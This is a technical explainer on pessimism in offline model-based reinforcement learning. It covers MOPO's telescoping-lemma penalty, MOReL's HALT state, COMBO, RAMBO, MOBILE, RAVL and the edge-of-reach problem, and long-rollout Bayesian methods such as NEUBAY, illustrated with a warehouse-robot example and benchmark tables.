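Without a safeguard against model errors, longer training can make a policy worse. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies without such a safeguard inside a model learned from fixed data. The policies did about as well as the offline methods of the time, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d their real returns could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, even though the data and the model stayed the same. Kidambi and colleagues suspect that the policies had begun to exploit the model's errors.

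Pessimism means lowering the estimated reward or value wherever the data provide little information. If the agent's estimate for every policy is at or below the policy's real return, any policy with a high estimate also has a high real return. The estimate may be far too low for some policies, and the agent will pass those over.

### From model error to a lower bound

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a penalty on the reward. It starts from an exact expression for how much the model overstates a policy's return.

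Let $W_j$ be the expected return if the first $j$ transitions come from the model and all later ones from the real environment. Then $W_0$ is the real return $\eta[\pi]$, and $W_\infty$ is the imagined return $\hat\eta[\pi]$. The gap between them is a sum of small changes:

$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j)$$

$W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. In both, the policy reaches a state $s_j$ and an action $a_j$ through the model. The next transition is real in $W_j$ and imagined in $W_{j+1}$, and everything after it is real in both. The difference is therefore a difference in real value between two next states:

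$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[V(s')]$$

Here $\hat T$ is the model, $T$ is the real environment and $V$ is the policy's real value function. Adding up the changes gives the telescoping lemma:

$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

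The lemma accounts for compounding error without a separate term, by adding up one-step errors at the states the imagined rollout reaches and weighting each by its effect on all later reward. Suppose the warehouse robot's last imagined step on the ice puts it on dry floor, in a state worth 90, but the real robot would have jammed against the shelving. If the jammed robot gets a reward of −1 on every step from then on, its state is worth −100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. So $G$ is 190, and this one prediction overstates the return from that point by $0.99 \times 190$, or about 188.

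An agent that knew $G$ could subtract $\gamma G$ from every imagined reward and obtain the exact real return from the model alone. The agent can't know $G$, which depends on the real environment, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound in two steps.

1. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The total variation distance is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, and at worst each misplaced bit swaps the worst state for the best. Hence $|G| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} D_{\text{TV}}(\hat T, T)$.
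2. The agent has an error estimate $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than this distance, for any state and action.

(Yu and colleagues use the same constant for rewards as low as $-r_{\max}$. Values then span twice the range, so the constant should double.) Together the two steps give

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

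The agent can now run any reinforcement learning algorithm in the model with the penalized reward $r - \lambda u$. The real return of any policy it finds is at least that policy's penalized return in the model.

Yu and colleagues also bound what the agent loses by being cautious. If $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along a policy's imagined rollouts, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

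$$\eta[\hat\pi] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big\{\eta[\pi] - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u$. The maximum includes the behaviour policy, for which the model should be accurate, so the learned policy should do at least nearly as well as the one that collected the data.

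### The penalty in theory and in practice

With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda = 0.99/0.01 = 99$. A total variation error of 0.01 then lowers the reward for a step by 0.99, almost the maximum. If the error were 0.01 everywhere, a policy with a perfect imagined return of 100 would have a penalized return of 1. The total penalty of 99 matches the simulation lemma's figure for the same numbers. But MOPO's penalty varies with the state and action, so a policy that meets this error on only ten steps loses less than 10.

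The loss bound is just as demanding. Even if $u$ is only 0.001 at every step of the behaviour policy's rollouts, the bound allows the learned policy to be 19.8 points worse than the behaviour policy.

In MuJoCo, any prediction that is even slightly wrong has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, so a valid $u$ would be 1 almost everywhere and the penalty would be 99 per step, whatever the robot did. Yu and colleagues also give a version that uses the Wasserstein distance. If the real value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, $\lambda$ becomes $\gamma L_v$, and the penalty for a prediction that is a centimetre off is very small. They prefer the total variation version because the agent generally has no way to verify $L_v$.

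In their experiments, they instead set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which they say lacks theoretical guarantees, and $\lambda$ to between 0.5 and 5 on the D4RL datasets. These values of $\lambda$ can't be compared directly with 99, because a standard deviation has the units of the state and a total variation distance has none. But they no longer come from the theorem, so the lower bound no longer holds. Such uncertainty estimates still rank errors fairly well on these robots.

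Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the rollout length, mostly from the values 1 and 5, by comparing the final performance of the resulting policies. An agent without access to the environment can't make this comparison. The choice matters a great deal, since the best weights that Lu and colleagues found for the same robots ranged from 0.21 to 39.

To see what the penalty contributes, Yu and colleagues removed it. Two of their test tasks use D4RL's medium-replay data. The other two give old data a new purpose, so that the agent has to go beyond the recorded behaviour. In one, HalfCheetah must jump as high as possible, and in the other, Ant must run at an angle of 30 degrees, although both robots' data come from policies that learned to run straight ahead. The figures are average returns:

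| Task | With penalty | Without penalty | With the true error as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 6,406 | 6,409 | 6,984 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 1,916 | 1,421 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 | −981 | 3,819 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 19 | not available |

The penalty made little or moderate difference on the medium-replay data. On the new tasks, the agent succeeded with the penalty and failed without it. However, the runs behind the average of −981 without the penalty varied enormously, and MBPO, which also has no penalty, reached 2,971 on the jumping task. The last column suggests that a better error estimate would not have helped much there.

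The practical method also falls short of the guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the behaviour policy. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOPO had a normalized score of 24, compared with 56 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 112 for copying the recorded actions.

### A soft penalty or a hard stop

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most $\alpha$. In practice, the agent trains four networks and calls a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair sends the imagined agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

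The two methods treat the icy shortcut differently. Say the dry route to the dock takes 30 steps and the shortcut takes 13, four of them on ice. With −1 per step, +100 at the dock and no discounting, the model values the dry route at 70 and the shortcut at 87. In the earlier example of a five-member ensemble, the standard deviation of the means was 0.014 metres on dry floor and 0.42 on unexplored ice. A MOPO-style penalty on this disagreement changes the scores as follows:

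| $\lambda$ | Dry route | Icy shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 87 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 78.0 |
| 20 | 61.6 | 50.9 |

The robot avoids the ice only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. With MOPO's own estimate, the largest predicted standard deviation, no value of $\lambda$ would keep the robot off the ice, because each network in that example predicted a standard deviation of 0.01 metres everywhere.

For MOReL, the largest pairwise difference was 0.04 metres on dry floor and 1.2 metres on ice. Any threshold between these values sends the imagined robot to HALT on its first icy step, so the robot takes the dry route, and would do so even if that route took 60 steps. The MOPO-style robot would then choose the ice, because at $\lambda = 20$ the 60-step dry route is worth only 23, which is less than the icy route. Neither method protects the robot in the aisle that froze overnight, because the networks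 all make the same wrong prediction there.

Yu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. This is reasonable if a wrong prediction does little harm. On the ice, however, the last wrong prediction overstated the return by 188, and the penalty for it at $\lambda = 5$ is only 2.1. The theory's $\lambda$ is so large because one bad transition can forfeit all later reward. A small tuned weight leaves out most of that loss, which HALT includes by construction.

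The reward in HALT also has to be low enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method that ends the rollout in a state with zero reward. Zero is pessimistic if rewards are positive, as they mostly are for the MuJoCo robots, but not for the warehouse robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot more than about 69 steps from the dock expects a negative return, so it would score better by driving onto the ice and ending the rollout. In their theorem, Kidambi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the largest possible reward, which makes HALT at least as bad as any real outcome.

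In their experiments, the return in the pessimistic model stayed close to the real return during training, and policies no longer collapsed late in training as they had without pessimism. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, but this gap doesn't show that a hard stop is better than a soft penalty. Lu and colleagues note that MOReL's scores come from a newer version of the datasets with better data, and they reached 65.2 by tuning a soft penalty for each dataset.

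### Pessimism without a penalty on the reward

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, dropped the uncertainty estimate and applied the pessimism to the value function. Their agent trains on real and imagined transitions together. While doing so, it also pushes $Q$ down on the states and actions in its imagined rollouts and up on those in the dataset. If the agent stored a separate value for every pair, each update would be

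$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \text{usual target} - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often the pair occurs in imagined rollouts, $d$ is how often it occurs in the data, $d_f$ is its frequency in the training mixture and $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose half the mixture is real. A pair that occurs only in imagination then loses $2\beta$, one that is equally common in both loses nothing, and one that is twice as common in the data gains about $0.67\beta$.

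COMBO therefore penalizes states and actions that appear more often in imagined rollouts than in the recorded data, whether or not the model is wrong about them. The ice gets the full penalty even if every network makes the same prediction there. A stretch of dry floor that no recorded trip crossed also gets the full penalty, though the model is probably right about it. With a large enough $\beta$, COMBO guarantees only that the learned value is too low on average over the starting states, so it can still be too high in some states.

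On the jumping task, COMBO reached an average return of 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. When a robot arm had to close a door using data from policies that had learned to open it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and MOReL 43%. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to poor uncertainty estimates in the older methods, and found that MOPO's estimate predicted the true error badly on the jumping and angled-running tasks. Lu and colleagues are less sure of the cause, since their tuned soft penalty matched COMBO's average on D4RL. COMBO does have a practical advantage because Yu and colleagues chose its settings without trying any policy in the environment, keeping those that gave imagined state-action pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones.

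RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, makes the model itself pessimistic. It treats learning as a game between the policy and the model:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}} \; \hat\eta_{\hat T}[\pi]$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the models that stay close to the best-fitting one on the recorded data. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to lower the policy's value, while a second term in the model's loss penalizes it for fitting the recorded transitions poorly. The warehouse data constrain the model's wheel grip on dry floor but not on ice, so training can change the model until the imagined robot skids into the shelving. The skid doesn't have to be realistic as long as it lowers the estimated value of the crossing. A Bayesian agent would instead weight all the models that fit the data by their plausibility.

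MOBILE, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, applies the penalty inside the Bellman update, the step that sets a new value from the reward and the value of the next state. Each model in the ensemble predicts its own next state, the agent computes a target from each, and the penalty is the standard deviation of these targets:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - \beta\,\operatorname{Std}_i\big[\,r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)\,\big]$$

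The subscript $i$ marks model $i$'s predictions. On ice, the five networks predicted that the robot would move 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 or 1.6 metres. In an open hall, where value rises by 1 per metre, the targets differ by a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the floor drops away after 1.5 metres, four of the next states might be worth 60 and the fifth −100, which gives the targets a standard deviation of 63. A penalty on state disagreement would be the same in both places. MOBILE's penalty is closer to the $G$ of the telescoping lemma, which is also a difference in value, but it relies on a value function trained on the same limited data.

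### Offline policies on real robots

All of these experiments took place in simulators. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained walking policies offline and ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. To their knowledge, no one had previously used an uncertainty-penalized offline method of this kind for full-scale tasks on physical robots.

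Li and colleagues' world model, RWM-U (earlier called RWM-O), takes as input the last 32 observations and actions, or 0.64 seconds of movement. A shared recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, feeds five small output networks. The average of their predictions becomes the next input, and the variance between them is the penalty $u$. Li and colleagues train the model on eight-step forecasts, but the policy learns from 100-step rollouts, or two seconds, in 4,096 imagined robots at once. They train the policy with PPO instead of MOPO's soft actor-critic. PPO is standard for legged robots and learns only from the current policy's rollouts.

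Singh tested a robot model with the same arrangement. Disagreement understated the error by a factor that grew with rollout length, so no single $\lambda$ would suit every step.

In simulation, Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing the penalty by training policies in a version of the world model without uncertainty estimates. For an arm that had to reach a target, removing the penalty did little harm if the data covered the task well. For the two walking robots, removing it led to collisions and falls. A weak penalty had a similar effect. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high imagined rewards but often failed to walk, while at 2 or above they stood in place or barely moved. A weight of 1 worked, so the usable range was narrow, and they found it by evaluating the finished policies.

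On the real robots, a penalty weight of 0.2 produced unstable gaits and frequent collisions, a weight of 1 produced stable walking, and a weight of 2 left the robots nearly motionless. The paper describes these outcomes without giving scores, and its hardware tests did not include a policy trained with no penalty.

They do report scores for ANYmal D with different mixtures of simulated and real training data:

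| Simulated steps | Real steps | Normalized performance on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator, without a world model, scored 0.88. The best offline policy, whose training data included about an hour of real walking, beat both. Performance fell when more real data replaced simulated data. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained fewer risky movements and failures than the simulated data. A model trained on examples of falls can predict that a bad step leads to one. Without such examples, the agent has to rely on the uncertainty penalty to avoid bad steps.

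### When the best action is missing from the data

Suppose someone has gritted the ice since the robot's last trip, so the shortcut is now safe. The dataset is the same and the networks disagree as much as before, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot still takes the dry route and gives up 17 points on every trip. A robot that could collect data would discover that the shortcut is safe with a single crossing, but an offline agent can't tell a useful unknown from a dangerous one.

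Kidambi and colleagues show that the loss depends on how soon the best policy enters unknown territory. Apart from a term for model error in the known region, MOReL's shortfall against the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 181 if that happens after ten steps, 73 after 100 and 1.3 after 500, out of a possible 200. A model that generalizes well makes the unknown region smaller and so reduces the loss.

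No other offline method can avoid this loss in general. Kidambi and colleagues construct a problem in which the best policy spends only about 0.2% of its discounted time on actions missing from the data. Any policy learned from those data alone still loses at least 1.2 points of return. The rewards on the missing steps could account for at most 0.4 of that loss. The rest comes from later rewards that those actions would have led to.

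They also trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for each robot, which differed only in the recorded behaviour. One came from an untrained policy and the other from a partly trained policy. Switching from the first to the second raised the score from 2,354 to 3,642 on Hopper and from 2,698 to 6,028 on HalfCheetah.

MOPO's performance on the angled-running task also depended on how far the new behaviour was from the data. When Ant had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction, MOPO's return of 2,531 beat the best recorded episode's 2,312. At 45 degrees, its return was 2,571, below the best recorded 3,169. At 60 degrees, its return was 841, about the average of the data. At 90 degrees, MOPO did not learn to run in the new direction, and its return was −503, compared with 839 for the best recorded episode.

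## Can stopping a rollout too early do harm?

When a rollout is cut short, a learned value estimate replaces the model's predictions for all later steps, and that estimate may be less accurate than the predictions would have been. Most of the offline methods above combine pessimism with short rollouts because they assume that a short rollout is the safe choice.

The value estimate at the end of a $k$-step rollout has a weight of $\gamma^k$. With a discount of 0.99, it dominates unless the rollout is long:

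| Rollout length | Weight on the value estimate | Effect on the target if the estimate is 50 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 48 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 18 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

Stopping after five steps is therefore a bet that the value function is more accurate than the model about nearly all of the future.

Errors in the values also add up from one update to the next. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes this build-up as one of the main obstacles to learning long tasks from value estimates. Each update can add its own bias, and information about a reward 500 steps away passes through 100 successive updates if each target covers five steps, but only five updates if each target covers 100 steps.

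### Values of states that can't occur

Suppose the warehouse robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can end up halfway through a shelf. The robot can never visit that state, so real experience can't correct its value, but the value network still assigns it one, say 80. The true value of the floor beside the shelf is 40. An update based on the imagined move from the floor into the shelf gives the floor a target of $-1 + 0.99 \times 80$, or about 78, so the robot learns to drive at the shelf.

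Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. They hypothesize that Dyna-style agents fail partly because they update the values of real states towards the values of simulated states, which may be unreachable or rarely visited.

Their remedy is to run the model backwards. A predecessor model takes a recorded state and predicts which earlier state and action could have led to it. The agent then updates the value of the imagined earlier state towards the value of the recorded one. If the model predicts an impossible earlier state, the agent gives a wrong value to a state it will never have to act from. When the agent imagines several steps back, it also has to use multi-step targets that reach the recorded state, because with one-step targets the update for the second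 step back would again rely on the value of an imagined state.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared forward and backward models, each with one-step and multi-step targets. In BorderWorld, a task they designed to expose the problem, every combination except the backward model with multi-step targets failed when the model was imperfect. They found the same pattern on three classic benchmark tasks. But a backward model also depends on the policy, because the policy affects which states usually come before a given one. If the robot starts approaching the dock from the other side, its old backward model is out of date even though the physics hasn't changed. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data under a fixed policy.

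### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that short rollouts can ruin learning even when the model is perfect. Improving the model should eliminate hallucinated values that come from imagining the robot inside a shelf, since a perfect model would never put it there, but it may not prevent the harm from short rollouts.

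Suppose the recorded trips cover the first 10 metres of a long, dry aisle, the robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts last five steps. An imagined robot can reach 14 metres on its fourth step and 15 metres on its fifth, but no policy can get it to 15 metres sooner. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach. Formally, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy reaches it at the last step $k$ of a rollout and no policy reaches it earlier. In a random environment, the second condition is instead that every policy has a negligible probability of reaching it earlier.

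The agent stores each imagined transition as a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and learns from it with the usual update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

This update changes the value at $s$ using the value at $s'$. The position at 15 metres appears in the store only as $s'$, because every rollout that reaches it ends before the agent tries an action from there. Its value therefore affects the value at 14 metres, but no update corrects it, however much imagined data the agent collects.

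Even a fixed error would do damage. Sims and colleagues prove that an error at the last state passes back along the rollout and shrinks only by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 100 at 15 metres adds about 96 to the estimated value of a state four steps earlier.

In a neural network the error can grow, because training on one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Suppose the robot's value estimates are 50 at 14 metres and 60 at 15 metres. The target for 14 metres is $-1 + 0.99 \times 60 = 58.4$. Raising the estimate to that target might also raise the one at 15 metres to 68.4, which makes the next target 66.7. If the two estimates keep rising together, 10 points apart, they level off only when the estimate at 14 metres reaches 890, although no state in the warehouse is worth more than 100. If the estimate at 15 metres rises 2% faster than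 the one at 14, both grow without limit.

The policy makes this worse by choosing the actions with the highest estimated values, which lead to the most overestimated states. As in model exploitation, the policy seeks out optimistic errors, but here the errors are in the value function.

### A test in two dimensions

Sims and colleagues checked this explanation in a very simple task. A point moves on a plane, and each action is added to its position ($s' = s + a$). Rollouts start at random places in a square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions. They last 10 steps, while the full task lasts 30. The agent trains on the true dynamics, so there are no model errors to exploit.

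The agent improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to move toward states and actions it had never observed, whose estimated values were too high by chance. After about 160 rounds it reached the edge-of-reach states, the value estimates grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training, inserting the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4% of states over the course of training, but the agent now learned the task. This is strong evidence that these few states caused the collapse, although an agent can't use this fix in practice because it would already need the correct values.

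### Replacing the learned model with the true one

To test whether the same thing happens on the standard benchmarks, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in MOBILE, a leading pessimistic method, with MuJoCo itself. They kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty falls to zero. The penalties in MOPO and MOReL also fall to zero, so the result doesn't depend on which of the three the agent uses.

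| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
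| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On Walker2d's medium-expert data, giving the agent a perfect model reduced its score from 115.2 to 7.7. The last column shows Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy. They describe the failure as complete on most datasets, which is fair for Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, the agent's score fell little or not at all on two datasets and by about a fifth on the third.

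The collapse with a perfect model doesn't prove that edge-of-reach states also cause the failures with learned models, but another measurement is evidence that they do. When Sims and colleagues trained in a learned model without a penalty, the estimated values rose above $10^{10}$. With a discount of 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The imagined rewards were below 10 per step and no higher than the true ones, so the agent can't have reached those values by exploiting states where the model predicted too much reward.

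Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties have mostly worked by accident. Models disagree more in regions far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing disagreement discourages the agent from going there. But the overlap is loose. On the three datasets they checked, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value functions was between 0.27 and 0.49.

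This also weakens earlier tests' evidence for model exploitation. If a policy fails when its penalty is removed, as MOPO's did on the jumping task, the cause could be exploding values rather than wrong predictions about the robot's movement.

### Pessimism about values

The remedy is called Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It drops the penalty on model uncertainty and is pessimistic about values instead. The agent trains $N$ value functions, usually ten, and all of them learn from the lowest estimate in the group:

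$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

At 12 metres along the aisle, where training updates every value function, the ten estimates might lie between 29 and 31, so taking the lowest reduces the estimate by only about a point. At 15 metres, where nothing has trained them, they might range from −20 to 85. The target for 14 metres then uses −20, so training doesn't push the policy towards 15 metres. An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions from becoming too similar. In the two-dimensional task, the value functions did disagree much more at the edge-of-reach states, and RAVL worked almost as well as inserting the correct values.

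RAVL takes this minimum from EDAC, an offline method without a world model. EDAC learns only from recorded actions, so its value functions can differ on any action that the behaviour policy would not have taken. RAVL learns from rollouts in which the current policy tries those actions, so its value functions differ mostly on states at the edge. This leaves the agent freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah's medium data, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

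With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over the twelve D4RL datasets for the three robots, close to MOBILE's 80.0. MOBILE is one of the best methods that penalize model uncertainty, and RAVL has no such penalty.

Sims and colleagues point out that learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach states matter more there than model errors. In other environments an agent may have to deal with both. RAVL alone would not keep the warehouse robot off the ice. The robot's rollouts cross the ice and continue on the far side, so training updates the values there, and the value functions can all assign similarly high values to crossing. In tests with camera images, Sims and colleagues got better results when they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL.

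### Averaging over the models that fit the data

RAVL makes the value estimate at the end of a short rollout more cautious. The alternative is to make rollouts so long that the estimate has little effect. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), also avoids treating uncertainty pessimistically.

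RAMBO's game against the worst model that fits the data is an example of worst-case reasoning. A Bayesian agent reasons about the average case instead. It chooses the policy with the best average return over the posterior, a probability distribution over models given the data:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[J(\pi, m)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi, m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, and $P$ is the posterior.

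Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One lever gives 1 point half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of that lever and none of the other. When an ensemble of reward models is trained on these data, the models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the untried lever as for the known one. If the penalty on this disagreement is large enough, the agent always pulls the known lever, whatever the other one gives.

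The Bayesian agent trains against many guesses about the unknown lever. It learns to try that lever for a while and then commit to whichever lever is better. Suppose it has 100 pulls and uses ten of them for the trial. If the unknown lever never pays, the agent earns about 45 points instead of 50. If it always pays, the agent earns 100. In the experiments, the agent likewise lost slightly when the unknown lever was worse and gained a lot when it was much better.

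The strategy requires the agent to see its rewards while it acts and change its behaviour in response. For robot tasks, NEUBAY therefore uses a policy with memory, which takes in the whole history of states, actions and rewards. It approximates the posterior with an ensemble of 100 networks, all treated as equally likely. Unlike MBPO, NEUBAY draws one network and keeps it for the whole rollout, so the ice might grip like dry floor throughout one rollout and be slippery throughout another. The policy can then learn to tell from the first slip which kind of world it is in. After deployment it adapts in the same way, using its memory without further training.

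### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Without a penalty, overestimated values become the main danger. Ni and colleagues extend the result of Sims and colleagues to policies with memory. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the error in the starting value is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in the final value estimate and the $\delta_j$ are the errors left over from fitting each update. A longer rollout shrinks the last term. The bound compares the estimate with the policy's value inside the model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which still grow with $H$.

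To limit those errors, NEUBAY measures ensemble disagreement on every recorded state and action and uses the largest value as its threshold. A rollout ends when its disagreement exceeds that threshold, and the only other cap is the length of the task. This is far more permissive than MACURA, which uses the 95th percentile as its threshold and caps rollouts at ten steps. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

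Rollouts of this length also need a model whose predictions don't diverge. Ni and colleagues added layer normalisation to the world model, which limits how far any one prediction can move the state. The bound on total movement then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, the worst errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it. Layer normalisation keeps the predictions within a plausible range, but they can still be wrong.

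Ni and colleagues then tightened the threshold, and in a separate test replaced it with fixed lengths. These are the average scores on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets:

| Where rollouts end | Average score |
|---|---|
| Largest disagreement in the data | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| Always after 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Always after 10 steps | 24.8 |
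| Always after 3 steps | 14.8 |

One in ten recorded transitions exceeds the 90th percentile, so a rollout would last only about ten steps even in completely familiar states. In the runs that failed, the estimated values were far above the returns the policies earned, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. Most of the benefit came from longer rollouts, since a fixed length of 256 steps did nearly three times as well as a fixed length of ten. Adapting the length to the uncertainty added about ten more points.

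HalfCheetah was again the exception, still scoring 98.7 with ten-step rollouts on medium-expert data, while Hopper scored 3.2 and Walker2d 4.5. This may be partly because HalfCheetah is the only one of the three robots whose episodes never end early because of a fall.

MBPO learned well with single-step rollouts, but it also collected new real data that could correct its overestimates. An offline agent can correct them only through its rollouts, so the rollouts have to be long enough to include what happens after an overestimated action.

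An agent can use long rollouts and still be pessimistic. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL could imagine up to 500 steps, because the value of its HALT state is fixed and needs no learned estimate. Sims and colleagues' claim that every method with an uncertainty penalty fails under a perfect model is therefore too broad, since their test used short rollouts. Lu and colleagues also got good results from longer rollouts with heavy penalties. ADM-v2, another method from 2026, combines a penalty with rollouts that run for the whole task. Ni and colleagues report that in its tests, very long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak.

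### Worst case or average case

The best pessimistic methods still score higher than NEUBAY on average. Besides the D4RL robots, Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on NeoRL, Adroit and AntMaze. NeoRL has similar robots but less varied data. In Adroit, a robot hand manipulates objects. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a world model |
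|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set new best scores on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues tuned it by testing finished policies in the true environment, and the methods they compare it with were tuned the same way.

The methods in these comparisons differ in many ways besides pessimism. A cleaner test is to add an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and change nothing else. A modest penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but the strongest penalty lowered the score on Walker2d's random data from 34.1 to 0. Averaged over the D4RL locomotion datasets, the score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with the modest one and 57.4 with the strongest.

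On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, so the large gap there doesn't show that NEUBAY needed more pessimism. Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to rare rewards, narrow data and the difficulty of modelling a robot that keeps bumping into walls.

NEUBAY's results depend more on the type of data than on the benchmark. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre but varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre and narrow behaviour. This partly fits the bandit example. If the recorded behaviour is poor, copying it achieves little, so there is more to gain from trying something else. With narrow data, the ensemble has to extrapolate to most of the environment, and its average is only as good as those extrapolations.

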